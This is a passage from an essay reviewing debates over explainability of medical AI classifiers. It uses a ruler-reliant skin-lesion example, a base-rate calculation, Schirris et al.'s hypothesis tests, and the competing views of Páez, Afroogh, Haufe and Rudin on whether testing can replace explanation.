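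Suppose a classifier like this responds to a color pattern in the lesion, to rulers, and to the brightness of the healthy skin around the lesion. It responds to rulers because doctors often placed them beside suspicious lesions in the training photographs, and it uses the skin's brightness to correct for the lighting.

| | What they need to know | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What changes the output, including rulers and lighting | Photographs of the same lesions edited to add or remove a ruler, or to change the brightness of the healthy skin |
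| Clinician | How likely this patient is to have melanoma, given the output, and when the classifier tends to fail | Biopsy results from similar patients, photographed with similar equipment |
| Disease researcher | Whether the color pattern accompanies melanoma in other patients, and what produces it | Measurements of biopsied lesions from other hospitals, followed by studies of the skin |

The developer's answer would include the healthy skin, since the classifier does use it. A clinician who knows that healthy skin is not a sign of melanoma might therefore reject a correct output. A disease researcher might waste time looking for a disease process in that skin.

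The clinician's answer depends on how common melanoma is among her patients. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions. If 20% of the lesions in a specialist clinic are melanomas, the probability that a flagged lesion is a melanoma is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

In a screening program where 2% of lesions are melanomas, the probability that a flagged lesion is a melanoma is only about 16%, lower than it would be where melanomas are more common. A heatmap would not show the clinician this difference. But a good record in the clinic could mislead the developer, because the classifier may be relying on rulers, which doctors there may also place beside suspicious lesions. The record could also mislead the researcher if she assumed that the classifier succeeded because of the color pattern.

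The researcher might find that the color pattern is more common in melanomas. A clinician could then mistake this pattern for the reason behind an output that depended on a ruler, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the classifier was safe. Measurements of the ABCDE signs carry the same risk. A measurement of asymmetry describes the lesion, and it is evidence about the classifier only if changing the asymmetry changes the output.

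### Explanations as hypotheses

The developer could write her explanation as a testable hypothesis, such as "this classifier is more likely to return 'melanoma' when there is a ruler". Schirris and colleagues define an explanation this way, and they tried the idea on a classifier that gives small squares of bowel tissue a cancer risk score. Based on earlier analyses, they hypothesized that aggressive tumors and tumor cells mixed with fat raise the score, and that well-organized tissue and immune cells lower it.

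They then moved the square slightly on the slide to include neighboring tissue, and recorded the new score. Including more fat among the tumor cells raised the score, as predicted, in one case from 6 to 11. But including healthy glands often raised it too, which contradicted the hypothesis. Immune cells raised the score in one place, although many other areas with immune cells had low scores. These tests are easy to run and use real tissue, but moving the square also removes tissue at the opposite edge, so they don't isolate one feature as well as editing out a ruler would.

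Schirris and colleagues also compared whole explanations. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, described each of 132 squares in words. It then used the description and one of four explanations to predict whether the classifier's score was high or low. The table shows the AUC of these predictions. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 squares | The 29 with the most extreme scores |
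|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score and cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise the score and tumor cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumor cells raise the score and immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed hypothesis | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The test separated the sensible explanations from the deliberately bad ones, but it didn't separate the simple explanation from the detailed one. Schirris and colleagues note that GPT-4o makes mistakes with medical images, so a low score doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong.

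A high score for predicting a classifier's outputs doesn't prove that an explanation is right. If doctors put rulers beside lesions with uneven color, the hypothesis that the classifier responds to uneven color will predict its outputs well even if the classifier responds only to rulers. To test the hypothesis, the developer needs photographs that show a ruler or uneven color, but not both.

### What users need

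Páez argues that the field should aim for understanding, and that what helps people understand a model depends on who they are. A doctor or parole officer is not expected to become a computer scientist, but researchers often build explanations that suit themselves. He accepts explanations that are not entirely true, since scientists also learn from idealized models that are literally false. He adds that even a clear explanation of a reliable system may not make people trust it, because trust also depends on their interests and how much risk they will accept.

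The philosopher Krishnan questions whether opacity is the right problem to focus on. She argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so demanding interpretability gives no guidance on how to prevent failures or discrimination. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it might prevent a model from working in new settings or worsen the decisions doctors make with it. One alternative he considers is reliabilism, which bases confidence in a model on its record instead of on an explanation.

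Evidence on whether explanations help doctors is mixed. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) mentions a study of 76 dermatologists in which heatmaps improved diagnostic accuracy. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. That figure includes the harm done by the biased outputs, so it doesn't show that the explanations made things worse. But the explanations did not help the clinicians recognize the bias, and doctors would most need an explanation when the AI was wrong.

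Afroogh, Haufe and colleagues argue that the field should stop trying to win users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact. For example, when a radiologist has found a lesion on a mammogram and is deciding whether to order a biopsy, a good saliency map only highlights the lesion she has already found. They want domain experts to test and certify AI systems so that other people can rely on the outputs as patients rely on prescriptions. Doctors have safely used acetaminophen for decades without fully understanding how it works.

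They would keep many existing explanation methods as tools for developers, under the name "model-centered interpretability". They also want separate research on when a model's output counts as scientific knowledge. They concede that certification could be slow and that experts have their own biases.

Afroogh and colleagues make a less convincing argument against the many current methods that explain a model with a second, simpler model. They say that if the second model is completely faithful, the first was never opaque, and that if it is not, a third model has to explain how the first two are related, and so on without end. But a partial explanation can answer one question without explaining everything else. A developer who shows that removing the ruler changes the output has found a fault, even if she knows little about the rest of the calculation.

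### Where the positions disagree

Despite their disagreements, Freiesleben and König, Haufe and colleagues, and Afroogh and colleagues all want research to start with a purpose and accept that developers need to examine their models. They differ more over what makes an explanation correct. Freiesleben and König think a method can correctly describe one aspect of a model even if users find the result hard to interpret. Haufe and colleagues think such a result shouldn't count as an explanation until someone has defined what it means and tested whether it supports the conclusions people will draw from it.

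Researchers also disagree about simplification. Páez would accept a somewhat inaccurate account that helps a doctor, while Afroogh and colleagues think such accounts create a false sense of understanding. Experiments could settle part of this by comparing doctors' decisions with and without the simplified account, as long as they include cases where the classifier is wrong.

Simpler models do not fully avoid the problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can understand directly. She calls the term "explanation" misleading because in this field it refers to understanding how a model works, not how the world works. Afroogh and colleagues describe her example of a dog photograph whose heatmaps for "husky" and "flute" are almost the same. Haufe and colleagues reply that even a simple weighted sum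 can give a large weight to a suppressor, so people still need to know how the data arose. A developer could see at once whether a readable model uses rulers, but a disease researcher would not learn from it what a color pattern has to do with melanoma.

The hardest disagreement to resolve is whether testing can replace explanation. A drug trial is a good model for certifying a classifier if future patients resemble those in the trial. Suppose every clinic that tests the skin-lesion classifier includes rulers in its photos. The classifier could pass and then miss melanomas in photos that patients take at home without rulers. An auditor with a faithful explanation method could find this fault before anyone was harmed, if she thought to check for rulers. Testing can catch failures that no explanation has revealed, so a hospital has good reason to ask for both.
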